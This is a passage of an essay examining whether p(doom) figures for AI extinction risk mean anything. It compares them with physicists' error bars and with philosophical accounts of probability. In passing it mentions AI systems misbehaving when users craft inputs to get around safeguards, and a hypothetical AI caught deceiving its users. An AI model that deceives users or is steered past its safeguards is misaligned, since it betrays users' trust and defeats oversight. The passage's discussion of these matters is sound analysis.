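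People also disagree about which observations are relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that current AI systems behave in alien ways when users give them strange inputs designed to get around their safeguards, and they take this as a reasonable guide to how a smarter AI would behave in a new environment. According to *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this behavior is poor evidence about superintelligent AI, because we have no reason to expect anyone to choose its inputs to make it misbehave.

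The post accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using unfalsifiable theories to hide a lack of evidence. The objection is to their account of how AI would behave, and would apply even if they never gave a probability. A 30% estimate based on a theory with many successful predictions would deserve more trust than the same estimate based on a theory with none.

Predictions that are both easy to check and relevant to extinction are hard to find. By 2024, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus had together given a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. They suggested forecasting changes in the labour market or military spending on AI instead. Those would be more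 useful to know about but are harder to define and measure.

### What physicists have said about p(doom)

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejects p(doom) outright. When Walker asked him and the psychologist Steven Pinker about it in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, apparently in late 2023, Deutsch answered that an argument over such numbers is about what is in someone's brain, not the real probability. He thinks the real probability is unknowable because a vast number of unknown forces will affect the outcome. He accepts probabilities for physical processes that are actually random, but not degrees of belief about other matters. He would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular kind of computer.

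Future knowledge is one of those unknown forces. As Deutsch told Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, a forecaster in 1900 would have left nuclear power out of any prediction about energy, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity could produce it.

Deutsch also thinks that the question "what's your p(doom)?" is a trap. Anyone who answers 0 or 1 breaks the Bayesians' own rules, since no evidence could then change their mind. If they answer one in a million, the questioner can say that this is far too high when civilisation is at stake, and demand that we do whatever it takes to avoid the risk. But that demand is justified only if the end of civilisation is treated as infinitely bad. If the loss is enormous but finite, one in a million and one in ten justify very different precautions, so Deutsch's argument is a stronger objection to treating the loss as infinite than to estimating its probability.

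Pinker was more sympathetic to numbers. He thinks stating a credence, especially when betting money on it, can protect people from mistakes such as judging how likely an event is by how vividly they can imagine it. But he added that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" a person may in effect be picking numbers at random, and he left open whether there was any basis for assigning a probability to AI killing us all.

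Michael Nielsen, who co-wrote a standard textbook on quantum computing, takes the danger of AI seriously but rejects the concept of p(doom). His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) calls it "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on choices that people can still make. He had often heard employees of AI companies use the term fatalistically, as if their own decisions couldn't change the result. Giving a separate probability for each policy would partly answer this objection, but people who publish a p(doom) rarely do that.

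Nielsen contrasts the AI debate with the history of time dilation, the relativistic effect that makes moving clocks run slow. As a teenager he thought it was obviously wrong, but he came to accept it because he couldn't explain many facts without it. Serious physicists no longer argue about whether it happens. In discussions of AI, he sees people change their minds about small things but rarely about whether the risk is large.

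He used to blame this on poor work, but now thinks the problem is extremely difficult, for reasons that affect both sides. A detailed and convincing recipe for destroying the world would be dangerous. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, and the forecast would then look wrong even if the worry had been justified. Astronomers don't have this difficulty when they predict an eclipse, because the prediction doesn't affect the Moon. Finally, people today can't describe in detail the routes to extinction that would take superhuman intelligence to devise.

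Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that many people dismiss the danger because they find it implausible that an AI would go rogue. He thinks the more basic danger is the power the technology would give people, including the power to make other dangerous technologies. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) is less certain. He says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety partly because he doesn't know how worried he should be.

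Other people with physics training publish high probabilities of doom, including Tegmark, at above 90%, and Amodei, whose doctorate is in physics, at 25%. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics, but he won it for work on neural networks and trained in psychology and AI, so he isn't another example.

A physicist's opinion of p(doom) doesn't have to match their opinion of the danger. Deutsch described the worry about AI doom as a passing fad, while Nielsen shares much of Tegmark's concern but won't give a probability. These are a few individuals who chose to speak publicly, so the evidence about what physicists in general think of p(doom) is anecdotal.

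## What stands behind an error bar in physics?

Physicists calculate their error bars, and other people can check each step of the calculation and compare the result with later measurements. Such comparisons have shown that physicists' error bars are often too small.

### Measuring gravity with a pendulum

Suppose we want to measure g, the acceleration of a falling object, using a small weight on a string. We first have to define the quantity exactly. Gravity is about 0.5% stronger at the poles than at the equator, so we will measure g in one particular room.

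Next we need a measurement model, a formula that connects the quantity we want with quantities we can measure. For a pendulum making small swings, it is

g = 4π²L / T²

where L is the length of the pendulum and T is the time it takes to swing out and back.

Then we estimate the inputs. We time the swing 25 times and get a mean of 2.006 seconds. The timings have a standard deviation of 0.010 seconds, which is a measure of their typical distance from the mean. Chance errors partly cancel in the mean, so we divide the standard deviation by √25 to get the mean's uncertainty, 0.002 seconds. A tape measure gives a length of 1.000 metres, and its maker guarantees it to within 3 millimetres. We have no reason to think one error within that range is more likely than another, so we treat them all as equally likely. The standard deviation of this flat distribution is its half-width divided by √3, or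 1.7 millimetres.

With these inputs, the formula gives g = 9.811 m/s². The timing is uncertain by 0.1%, and because the formula squares T, this makes g uncertain by 0.2%, or 0.020 m/s². The length is uncertain by 0.17%, which makes g uncertain by 0.017 m/s².

We could simply add the two to get 0.037, but the errors are unrelated and will often partly cancel. Physicists therefore combine independent uncertainties "in quadrature", which means adding their squares and taking the square root:

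√(0.020² + 0.017²) = 0.026

We report g = 9.811 ± 0.026 m/s², where 0.026 m/s² is one standard uncertainty, meaning an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation.

The timing contributes a statistical uncertainty and the tape a systematic one. If we took 2,500 timings instead of 25, the statistical part would shrink from 0.020 to 0.002, but the total would only fall to 0.017. More timings would not reduce the systematic part, because a tape that is 2 millimetres too long causes the same error every time we use it.

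An error bar covers only the errors we thought to include. The pendulum formula assumes small swings. If we let the weight swing 20 degrees to each side, each swing takes about 0.8% longer than the formula predicts, and our value for g will be about 0.15 m/s² too low. That is nearly six times the uncertainty we reported. But anyone who reads our report can see which formula we used, notice the problem and repeat the measurement with smaller swings.

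### Degrees of belief in the official rules

The international rules for evaluating and stating measurement uncertainty are in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known by its subtitle, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. It is published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose eight member organisations include the international unions of pure and applied physics and chemistry.

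The Guide distinguishes two ways to evaluate an uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated observations, such as our 25 timings. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, earlier measurements or experience with similar instruments. We made a Type B evaluation when we combined the maker's guarantee with our own assumption that all errors within its limits were equally likely.

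Type A and Type B don't correspond exactly to statistical and systematic uncertainty, because they describe how we evaluated an uncertainty and not what caused it. For example, if we checked the tape 20 times against a more accurate instrument, we could make a Type A evaluation of its systematic error.

A Type B evaluation uses an assumed probability distribution, which the Guide describes as "based on the degree of belief that an event will occur". The Guide adds that Type A and Type B evaluations both "employ recognized interpretations of probability". *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) argues that assessing possible systematic errors always requires some subjective judgement. A physicist who rejected every number that depended on a degree of belief would therefore have to reject many error bars.

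However, judgement has a limited role in the pendulum measurement, whereas in most p(doom)s it determines the estimate itself. If a critic thought we were too optimistic about the tape and used the full 3 millimetres as its standard uncertainty, the combined uncertainty would rise from 0.026 to 0.036, but the estimate would stay at 9.811.

Physicists haven't always reported error bars. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau made the first laboratory measurement of the speed of light that didn't depend on astronomical data. He shone a beam through the gaps in a spinning cogwheel towards a distant mirror. At some speeds the returning light hit a tooth, and at others it passed through the next gap, so he could calculate the speed of light from the speed of the wheel. He averaged 28 measurements and gave no uncertainty. But he got consistent results when he varied the conditions, including the speed of the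 wheel and the distance to the mirror. He also promised the French Academy of Sciences a fuller account that its members could scrutinise.

Marie Alfred Cornu repeated the experiment in the 1870s with improved apparatus, as Beauchemin and Staley recount in *Uncertainty* (2026). He aimed for a precision of 0.1% and argued that each source of error was small enough to allow it. He devoted at least 75 pages of a 300-page report to possible errors. In 1876 he reported a speed of 300,400 ± 300 km/s. The modern value is 299,792 km/s, so his result was too high by about twice his stated uncertainty.

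Beauchemin, a physicist, and Staley, a philosopher, argue that a measurement needs an inquiry into what could have changed the result, even if the inquiry doesn't produce a number. By that standard, a p(doom) without an error bar could be respectable if its author had tested how much it changes under different assumptions and methods. The college graduates' estimates of extinction would fail such a test, because they fell sharply when the question was asked in a new format with examples of rare events.

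### What a 95% interval promises

Measurement errors often roughly follow the normal distribution, the bell curve. If they follow it exactly, the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the estimate about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time. For our pendulum, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.76 to 9.86 m/s².

For frequentists, also called classical statisticians, the 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval. If many people measured g in this way, and their model and uncertainties were right, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Frequentists don't say that g has a 95% probability of lying in this particular interval, because they define probability as a long-run frequency and g has a single fixed value in the room.

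The difference matters when we know something about the quantity besides the measurement. Suppose we weigh a speck of dust by weighing a dish with and without it, using a method with a standard uncertainty of 1 milligram. We get −2.5 milligrams, so the 95% interval runs from −4.5 to −0.5. Nothing weighs less than zero, so we can be certain this interval doesn't contain the true value. This can happen even if we made no mistake. If the speck weighs almost nothing, about one weighing in 40 will give an interval entirely below zero.

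A Bayesian would avoid this result by starting with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what we believe before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the measurement:

P(mass | reading) ∝ P(reading | mass) × P(mass)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, which is zero for negative masses, so the final interval contains only possible masses.

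A Bayesian can say that the mass has a 95% probability of lying in the final interval, but the interval depends on the prior. Someone who expects specks of dust to weigh about a milligram will get a different answer from someone who expects a thousandth of a milligram. For the pendulum, any sensible prior would give almost the same interval, because the measurement is much more informative than the prior. Data about human extinction are much weaker, so people with different priors can still reach very different probabilities from the same evidence.

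Physicists disagree about whether to use classical or Bayesian methods. In *Why Isn't Every Physicist a Bayesian?*, Cousins (1995) explained why most particle physicists had used classical methods and predicted that they would probably continue to. He also thought that many of them often reasoned like Bayesians without realising it, and gave simple examples in which each approach leads to unsatisfying results. Giulio D'Agostini, another particle physicist, is a committed Bayesian. He regards subjective probability as the natural way to express how plausible something is, and was optimistic that his colleagues would come to use Bayesian reasoning consciously. So a physicist can object to a particular p(doom) because too little evidence supports it, without objecting to degrees of belief in general.

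### Five sigma and zero events

Before particle physicists claim a discovery, they calculate how often chance would produce a result as striking as theirs if there were nothing new to find. By convention, this probability must be below about 1 in 3.5 million, which is the chance that a draw from a normal distribution lands more than five standard deviations, or "five sigma", above the mean.

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) traces the five-sigma convention to frequent failures to confirm less significant results. A strict threshold helps because physicists look for new effects in so many places. If they search 1,000 places where there is nothing to find, they should expect at least one false alarm at three sigma. At five sigma, the chance of any false alarm in all 1,000 searches is about 1 in 3,500.

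The figure of 1 in 3.5 million covers only chance, and only if the physicists have modelled chance correctly, so it is not the probability that the discovery is false. In 2011 an experiment in Italy found that neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, seemed to arrive slightly earlier than light would have. The effect had a significance of about six sigma, but its main cause turned out to be a badly connected cable.

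Physicists can also set an upper limit on the probability of an event they have never observed. Some theories predict that protons decay, for example, but nobody has seen one decay. If each of N independent trials has a probability p of producing an event, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When N is large, the limit is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Suppose a detector monitors 10³³ protons for a year, would detect any decay, and records none. The probability that a given proton decays within a year is then below 3 in 10³³, at 95% confidence.

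This result is an upper limit, so the true probability could be much smaller, or zero. Physicists have used similar limits to argue that particle colliders are safe. But a useful limit requires many comparable trials. After one trial without an event, the exact upper limit is 95%, and after ten it is still 26%. Years without an AI catastrophe are not comparable trials, because AI systems become more capable each year.

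### How well error bars have performed

The recommended values of physical constants provide a long record of error bars that we can check. One example is the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. In 1963 the recommended value of its inverse was 137.0388 ± 0.0006. By 1969 it was 137.03602 ± 0.00021, more than four combined standard uncertainties lower. The 1963 compilers had thrown out the wrong data when measurements conflicted.

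Henrion and Fischhoff studied the history of such measurements and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. They used a "surprise index", the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 times the old result's standard uncertainty. If the old error bars described the new results correctly, the index would be 2%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that it was between about 10% and 40%.

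Errors in the new results could explain part of that. If both measurements are equally precise and both error bars are accurate, about 10% of new results will still count as surprises. But new measurements are usually more precise than old ones, which lowers that share, and even 10% would not explain an index of 40%.

Bailey avoided the problem by using the uncertainties of both measurements. He collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs, and calculated

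z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the results and u₁ and u₂ their standard uncertainties. Results of 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4, for example, differ by 20, and their combined uncertainty is 5, so z is 4. The table gives the share of disagreements larger than two, three and five combined uncertainties.

| Measurements | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
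| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

Ordinary disagreements are a few times more common than they would be under a normal distribution, and very large ones are tens of thousands of times more common. Disagreements of more than ten combined uncertainties would practically never happen under that distribution, but in nuclear physics they made up 0.9% of the total.

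Some of these were plain mistakes. In a comparison of measurements of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31. But very careful scientists also produced outliers. Even for the best laboratories working with well-understood methods, Bailey expects about 0.1% of results to be more than five sigma out, a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution.

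The error bars in Bailey's data were still informative. In particle physics, 84% of pairs of measurements agreed to within two combined uncertainties, which would be unlikely if physicists made up their error bars. The error bars are much less reliable as a guide to extreme errors. Medical researchers' error bars did about as well as physicists'.

Forecasts have a worse record than measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a statistical model fitted to past errors, in which about 25% of physical measurements and almost half of projections of population and energy use miss by more than two stated standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the energy forecasters gave high and low values without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them, so the researchers had to assume 68%. Still, p(doom) is a forecast, so we shouldn't expect an error bar around it to be as reliable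 as one in physics.

### How physicists catch their mistakes

Physicists look for hidden errors by changing the conditions of an experiment and checking whether the result changes. They can still miss a cause nobody has thought of. During the first five years of LEP, a particle collider at CERN, nobody considered that local trains might affect measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a heavy subatomic particle. Then better monitoring revealed unexpected variations in the collider's magnetic field. Investigators eventually traced them to electric current leaking from the railway and flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe.

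Finding an error can take much longer. In 1996 a team at Germany's national measurement institute reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one. It took eight years to find the mistake, a plausible but wrong assumption about one part of the apparatus. At NIST, the American counterpart, a ring that held samples in place slowly slipped over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives. Colleagues knew for some years that those results disagreed with others before anyone found out why.

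Some disagreements last for decades. In a review of the physical constants, NIST (2021) reported that sixteen measurements of the gravitational constant from the previous 40 years still conflicted. By then, better measurements of hydrogen had partly resolved a dispute about the proton's size that began in 2010.

Agreement between measurements can also be misleading. Bailey found that physics results agree better when they are published close together. This could be because physicists use the same methods, or because they look harder for mistakes when a result is unexpected. Either would make the record look better than it is. The laboratory comparisons may do worst in the table partly because the participants didn't know what answer to expect.

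Physicists eventually expose many of these errors because their measurements keep improving. In nuclear and particle physics, uncertainties typically halve about every 15 years. By 1972 physicists had measured the speed of light to within 1.1 metres per second, an uncertainty about 270,000 times smaller than Cornu's, and could see how far off he had been.

Physicists use judgement, are often overconfident and sometimes follow the crowd, so none of this is unique to p(doom). But when we misjudge the tape measure, the mistake affects one term in a published formula, and a critic can change that term or measure the string again with a better tape. Someone who doubts a p(doom) estimate usually has neither a formula to check nor a better instrument to use.

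## Can an event that happens only once have a probability?

In any one room, g has a single value whether or not anyone measures it. It is less clear that human extinction has a true probability that a p(doom) could get right or wrong. Humanity can go extinct only once, so nobody can count how often it happens. Philosophers disagree about whether such an event can have a probability, mainly because they disagree about what a probability is.

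### Probability as a frequency

John Venn, a Victorian logician best known for his diagrams, thought that probability belongs to a series of similar events. We can't predict whether the next coin toss will land heads, but the share of heads in a long series settles near one half, and Venn took the probability to be this share. Writing about male and female births, he said that "probability is nothing but that proportion".

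The philosopher Alan Hájek quotes this line in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) and points out some awkward results of Venn's definition. If we toss a fair coin once, the share of heads is either 0 or 1. If we toss it an odd number of times, the share can't be one half, so the coin counts as biased. If we never toss it, it has no probability of landing heads.

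The mathematician Richard von Mises avoided these results by defining probability for imaginary infinite series, which he called collectives. In a collective, the share of each outcome must approach a fixed limit as the series gets longer. The limit must also stay the same if we pick out some of the trials by a rule that uses only their position and the results of earlier trials, so a gambler can't improve his odds by using such a rule to choose when to bet. A series that alternates forever between heads and tails fails this second condition, because picking every other toss gives only heads or only tails.

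In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises holds that the only aim of probability theory is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance. His maxim was "first the collective, then the probability", which Yap (2022) considers still relevant because no sensible collective includes a unique event. Von Mises thought that even "probability of death" had no meaning for a single person, although an insurer can set prices using the share of 40-year-olds who die within a year. By this standard, a p(doom) has no meaning either, so we can't call it too high or too low.

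A critic who rejects p(doom) on these grounds would also have to call an election forecast for one candidate meaningless, along with a surgeon's estimate of whether a particular patient will survive an operation. Hájek adds that every series in the real world is finite, so strictly speaking von Mises couldn't give a probability of death for a million people either. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize p(doom) but accept probabilities for one-off events in principle.

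### Probability as a physical tendency

Physicists give probabilities to single events. A radium atom has a probability of about one half of decaying within 1,600 years, and this seems to be true of each atom, however many others there are. In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that such a probability is a propensity, a tendency of a physical situation to produce a certain outcome. At first he attributed propensities to repeatable experiments. On this view, a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads if our way of tossing it tends to produce long series with about half heads.

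Nobody can repeat the development of AI from the same starting point. Popper later dropped the need for repetition and described propensities as properties of "the whole physical situation". On that view, the world may now have some propensity to end in an AI catastrophe, and that propensity would change as companies and governments act. But it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test a claim about the propensity of a single event, so he considers such claims "metaphysical rather than scientific".

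Physicists can give a single atom a probability of decaying by using a law they have tested on a great many atoms. The philosopher David Lewis defined physical probabilities in a similar way. Very roughly, he took them to be the probabilities in the set of laws that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with everything that happens in the universe. Under this definition, even an atom that was the only one of its kind could have a probability of decaying, because the same law covers other kinds. A law covering all civilisations that build advanced AI could likewise give ours a probability of extinction, but nobody knows of such a law.

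Propensities also work only from cause to effect, as the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1985. A sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive test has no propensity to have come from a sick patient. A doctor still wants to know how likely it is that the patient is sick. Similarly, someone who catches an AI system deceiving its users may ask how likely it is that the system has dangerous goals. The system either already has them or doesn't, so the question is how strongly the evidence supports the claim that it does.

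### Probability as a degree of belief

For Bayesians, a probability is a degree of belief, so an event can have one without being part of a series or the result of a repeatable experiment. We can be 30% confident that a candidate will win the next election, or that a missing ship sank in a storm 300 years ago. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, separately developed this view in the 1920s and 1930s. Both used bets to measure beliefs.

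Your credence in an event is the price, in pounds, at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If that price is 30p, your credence is 0.3.

Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.3 that an event will happen and 0.8 that it won't. They will pay £0.30 for a bet on the event and £0.80 for a bet against it, or £1.10 in total. Exactly one of the bets will win and pay £1.00, so they will lose £0.10 whatever happens. Credences that add up to less than 1 also guarantee a loss. Someone with credences of 0.3 and 0.5 would sell the two bets for £0.80 and then have to pay out £1.00.

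A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A bookmaker can make one against anybody whose credences break the rules of probability. In 1955 John Kemeny proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences obey the rules. The argument for obeying the rules needs both results, because there would be little point in obeying them if it didn't protect us.

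The same reasoning applies to more complicated beliefs. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, but 10% for this happening through a loss of control. Different people gave those answers, but a person who held both views would sell a £1 bet on the first event for 5p and buy a £1 bet on the second for 10p. They would lose at least 5p whatever happened, because whenever the second bet paid them £1, they would also owe £1 on the first.

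The betting argument is a reason to keep our credences consistent, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate. LeCun can give doom 0.01% and survival 99.99%, Yudkowsky can give doom 95% and survival 5%, and no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from either. Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a person could even be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe without breaking the laws of probability.

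Real bets are also a poor way to measure beliefs about the end of the world. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him £1 million if the world ended. The money would have been of little use to him then, so the price he paid is almost no evidence of what he believed. Some Bayesians avoid this difficulty by asking what price a person considers fair, whether or not the person would place the bet.

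The philosopher James Joyce gave an argument in 1998 that doesn't involve money. Each claim scores 1 if it turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, and the error of a credence is the square of its distance from that score. If the event happens, the person with credences of 0.3 and 0.8 has a total error of 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.13. If it doesn't happen, the total is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 give lower totals in both cases, 1.125 and 0.125. Joyce proved that people with inconsistent credences can always improve on them in this way. But the improvement here is tiny, and the proof doesn't help us choose between 0.25 and any other consistent credence.

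Other arguments lead to similar conclusions. The American physicist Richard Cox showed in 1946 that if we measure plausibility with numbers and reason consistently, those numbers must, under some further assumptions, follow the rules of probability. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they had a definite probability for every event.

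Bayesians add a rule for learning. When we become certain of some new evidence, our new credence in a claim should equal our old credence in the claim given that evidence. Subjective Bayesians in de Finetti's tradition require nothing more. Objective Bayesians believe that the evidence largely determines what our credences should be, and the strictest think it allows only one credence in each claim. If LeCun and Yudkowsky have the same evidence, a strict objective Bayesian must conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake. A subjective Bayesian can accept both figures as rational, but then we can't learn much about the danger from either figure.

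### Are these numbers useful?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends probabilities for one-off events mainly because they are useful, and says little about the philosophy (*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, 2024). He gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

Alexander first argues that percentages are a simpler way to express likelihood than phrases are. Suppose a team of experts concludes that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy by then, but the three trips are obviously not equally unlikely. We could invent more phrases to tell such cases apart and then try to agree on what each one means, but he thinks percentages already give us about 100 options that everybody understands.

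In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast, Chugg and Masrani reply that Alexander's use of probability is what cripples communication. They quote an essay on superforecasting by Michael Story. According to Story, Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British government, said that some of the most useful material he received during the pandemic explained in words what was going on, rather than forecasting, and that this helped people think about their options.

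Someone trying to stop an outbreak needs to know how the virus spreads. But a hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare also needs to know roughly how likely a large wave is, and "quite likely" is too vague. We can give both an explanation and a number. Chugg and Masrani's complaint is fairest when a p(doom) appears in a headline with no explanation.

Alexander denies that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He compares saying that Bengio's p(doom) is 20% to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Such a statement isn't an argument in itself, he argues, but it shows that a knowledgeable person has arguments we can read. Climatologists agree with each other, though, which weakens the comparison. The simple Bayesian rule for deferring to an expert is to adopt their probability as your own. If you trust a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of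 rain, your credence in rain should be 10%. But nobody can adopt both Bengio's 20% and LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%.

Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. He asks for the probability of heads in three cases:

1. The coin is fair.
2. The coin may be biased, but you don't know which way.
3. You don't know whether it is a coin, a roulette wheel or a presidential election. Someone has divided the possible outcomes into two groups and arbitrarily called one of them "heads", without telling you which.

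The answer is 50% each time, although you know much less in the last case than in the first. Alexander concludes that 50% describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much thought went into it can ask. He compares asking whether vaccines cause autism with asking whether drinking monkey blood does. "No" is a perfectly good answer to both, although dozens of excellent studies support the first "no", and we believe the second only because it would be strange if monkey blood caused autism.

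Chugg and Masrani call it "insane" to let 50% mean both "equally likely" and "I have no idea". Alexander is right if all we want is a fair price for a single bet, which is the same in all three cases. But the cases differ in how much new evidence should change our probability. Suppose we think the second coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and consider both equally likely. If the first toss lands heads, we should be 90% confident that the coin is biased towards heads, and our probability of heads on the next toss becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, whereas for the coin we know to be fair it stays at 0.5.

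Listeners therefore have good reason to ask what a p(doom) is based on. A 10% from someone who has studied AI for a decade should probably move less after one surprising experiment than a 10% from someone who first heard of the problem last week. Alexander's advice to ask the speaker works well in conversation but is less useful to a newspaper reader looking at the median answer of 2,778 researchers.

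Alexander's best argument concerns good forecasters such as Samotsvety, a group that wins forecasting competitions and makes money on prediction markets. If Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will face impeachment, he argues, that number has properties that 38% doesn't have. About 17% of the events they give this probability happen. Other good forecasters would arrive at a similar number, and their number would rise if impeachment became more likely. An oil trader who relied on Samotsvety's numbers would do better over time than one who picked numbers at random. If a critic still objects to calling the number a probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

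This is a good answer to von Mises. An impeachment happens only once, but we can group a forecast of it with other forecasts by the same people and check how accurate they were. In the 2023 dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, one speaker makes a similar point from the frequentist side, saying that frequentists study how well a method performs and that a Bayesian probability is itself a method with good properties for estimating whether a claim is true.

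But good results over a whole series don't guarantee good results on every kind of question in it. Chugg and Masrani describe this as the difference between "marginal" and "conditional" guarantees. Suppose a group gives each of 1,000 events a 17% chance, and 170 happen, exactly as predicted. Suppose also that 900 of the events were political and 100 technological, and that 162 of the political events happened but only eight of the technological ones. The group was about right on politics (18%), but its forecast for technology was about twice the actual rate (8%). A record like Samotsvety's shows that probabilities for one-off events can carry information, but it doesn't settle whether forecasting skill extends to human extinction.

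### Do we need credences at all?

Masrani (2020), in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, objects to probabilities that neither data nor simulations constrain, because he thinks they measure only how confident the speaker feels. He isn't a frequentist, and his research is in Bayesian machine learning.

Masrani takes his example from the philosopher Toby Ord, who started from the overall view of experts that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert, and that the chance is 0.00001%. A third expert then shouts that it is a thousand times greater than one half, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed one. Masrani thinks we learn nothing from such an exchange, because anybody can make up a number and defend it this way.

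We learn very little if the experts stop there, but the three numbers still aren't equally good. The third breaks the rules of probability. Evidence can also make a credence look better or worse, even if nobody can calculate the correct one. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Someone who gives the second number, 0.00001%, would have to explain what all of them had missed.

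Masrani's alternative comes from Popper, who thought that knowledge grows when people guess at solutions and criticise them. Deutsch holds a similar view, and argues that scientists look for good explanations and don't need credences in their theories. The negation of a good explanation usually explains nothing. For example, the theory that nuclear fusion powers the Sun explains a great deal, but the bare claim that something else powers it doesn't explain anything. Yet the two credences must add up to 1, which treats the theory and its negation as rivals of the same kind. General relativity and quantum theory contradict each other, so a consistent Bayesian has to give a probability of zero to both being exactly true. Physicists still use both because each is the best explanation they have of what it covers.

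This is a serious objection to ranking scientific theories by their probability. It is weaker against p(doom), because extinction before 2100 is an event, not an explanation. Survival and extinction are both possible, so it makes sense to ask which is more likely. Deutsch's argument that we can't foresee future knowledge is more relevant, but it may prove less than he wants. A forecaster in 1900 couldn't have foreseen nuclear power, but could still have been confident that Britain would be burning coal in 1910.

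Masrani thinks we can make decisions without credences too. He discusses an older example of Alexander's, in which NASA tells the president that an alien spacecraft will land within 24 hours. The president has no model of alien visits but would probably alert the military, and wouldn't alert banana plantations. Alexander takes this to mean that the president considers an attack more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani replies that the president would think of several actions and reject those that didn't survive criticism. Warning the banana plantations would accomplish nothing, so the president wouldn't ask his advisers about it.

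But the president can know that it would accomplish nothing only if he thinks the aliens are unlikely to want bananas. This is a judgement of probability, though it doesn't need a number. Masrani's method usefully encourages people to look for new options. When a friend asked him whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested working part-time or taking a leave of absence, and estimating a probability would not have produced those ideas. Applying the method to AI, Masrani first decided to do nothing about the risk, but he changed his mind after reading criticism from Yudkowsky, Alexander and others, and now considers it most defensible to spend time and resources on the problem. So a person can take AI risk seriously without relying on a p(doom).

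### Does knowing nothing mean 50%?

Alexander also considers the objection that we know even less about AI than about rockets or politics. He replies that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. This follows the principle of indifference, under which we should give several possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them.

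If we give every possibility the same probability, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If they are "AI destroys humanity" and "AI doesn't destroy humanity", each gets 50%. If they are "AI destroys humanity", "AI does great harm but humanity recovers" and "AI does no great harm", the first gets one third, even though we have learned nothing new.

The betting argument also counts against the 50% rule. Suppose someone knows nothing about what might end humanity, and so gives a 50% probability to each of AI, nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid being what finally kills everyone. They would pay 50p for a £1 bet on each, or £2 in total. At most one of the four bets can win, so they are certain to lose at least £1.

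The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known version of the problem, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot and we know nothing else about them. The probability that a cube has sides shorter than half a foot then depends on whether we treat all lengths, areas or volumes as equally likely. With lengths, it is 1/2. With areas, it is 1/4, because such a cube has faces of less than a quarter of a square foot. With volumes, it is 1/8.

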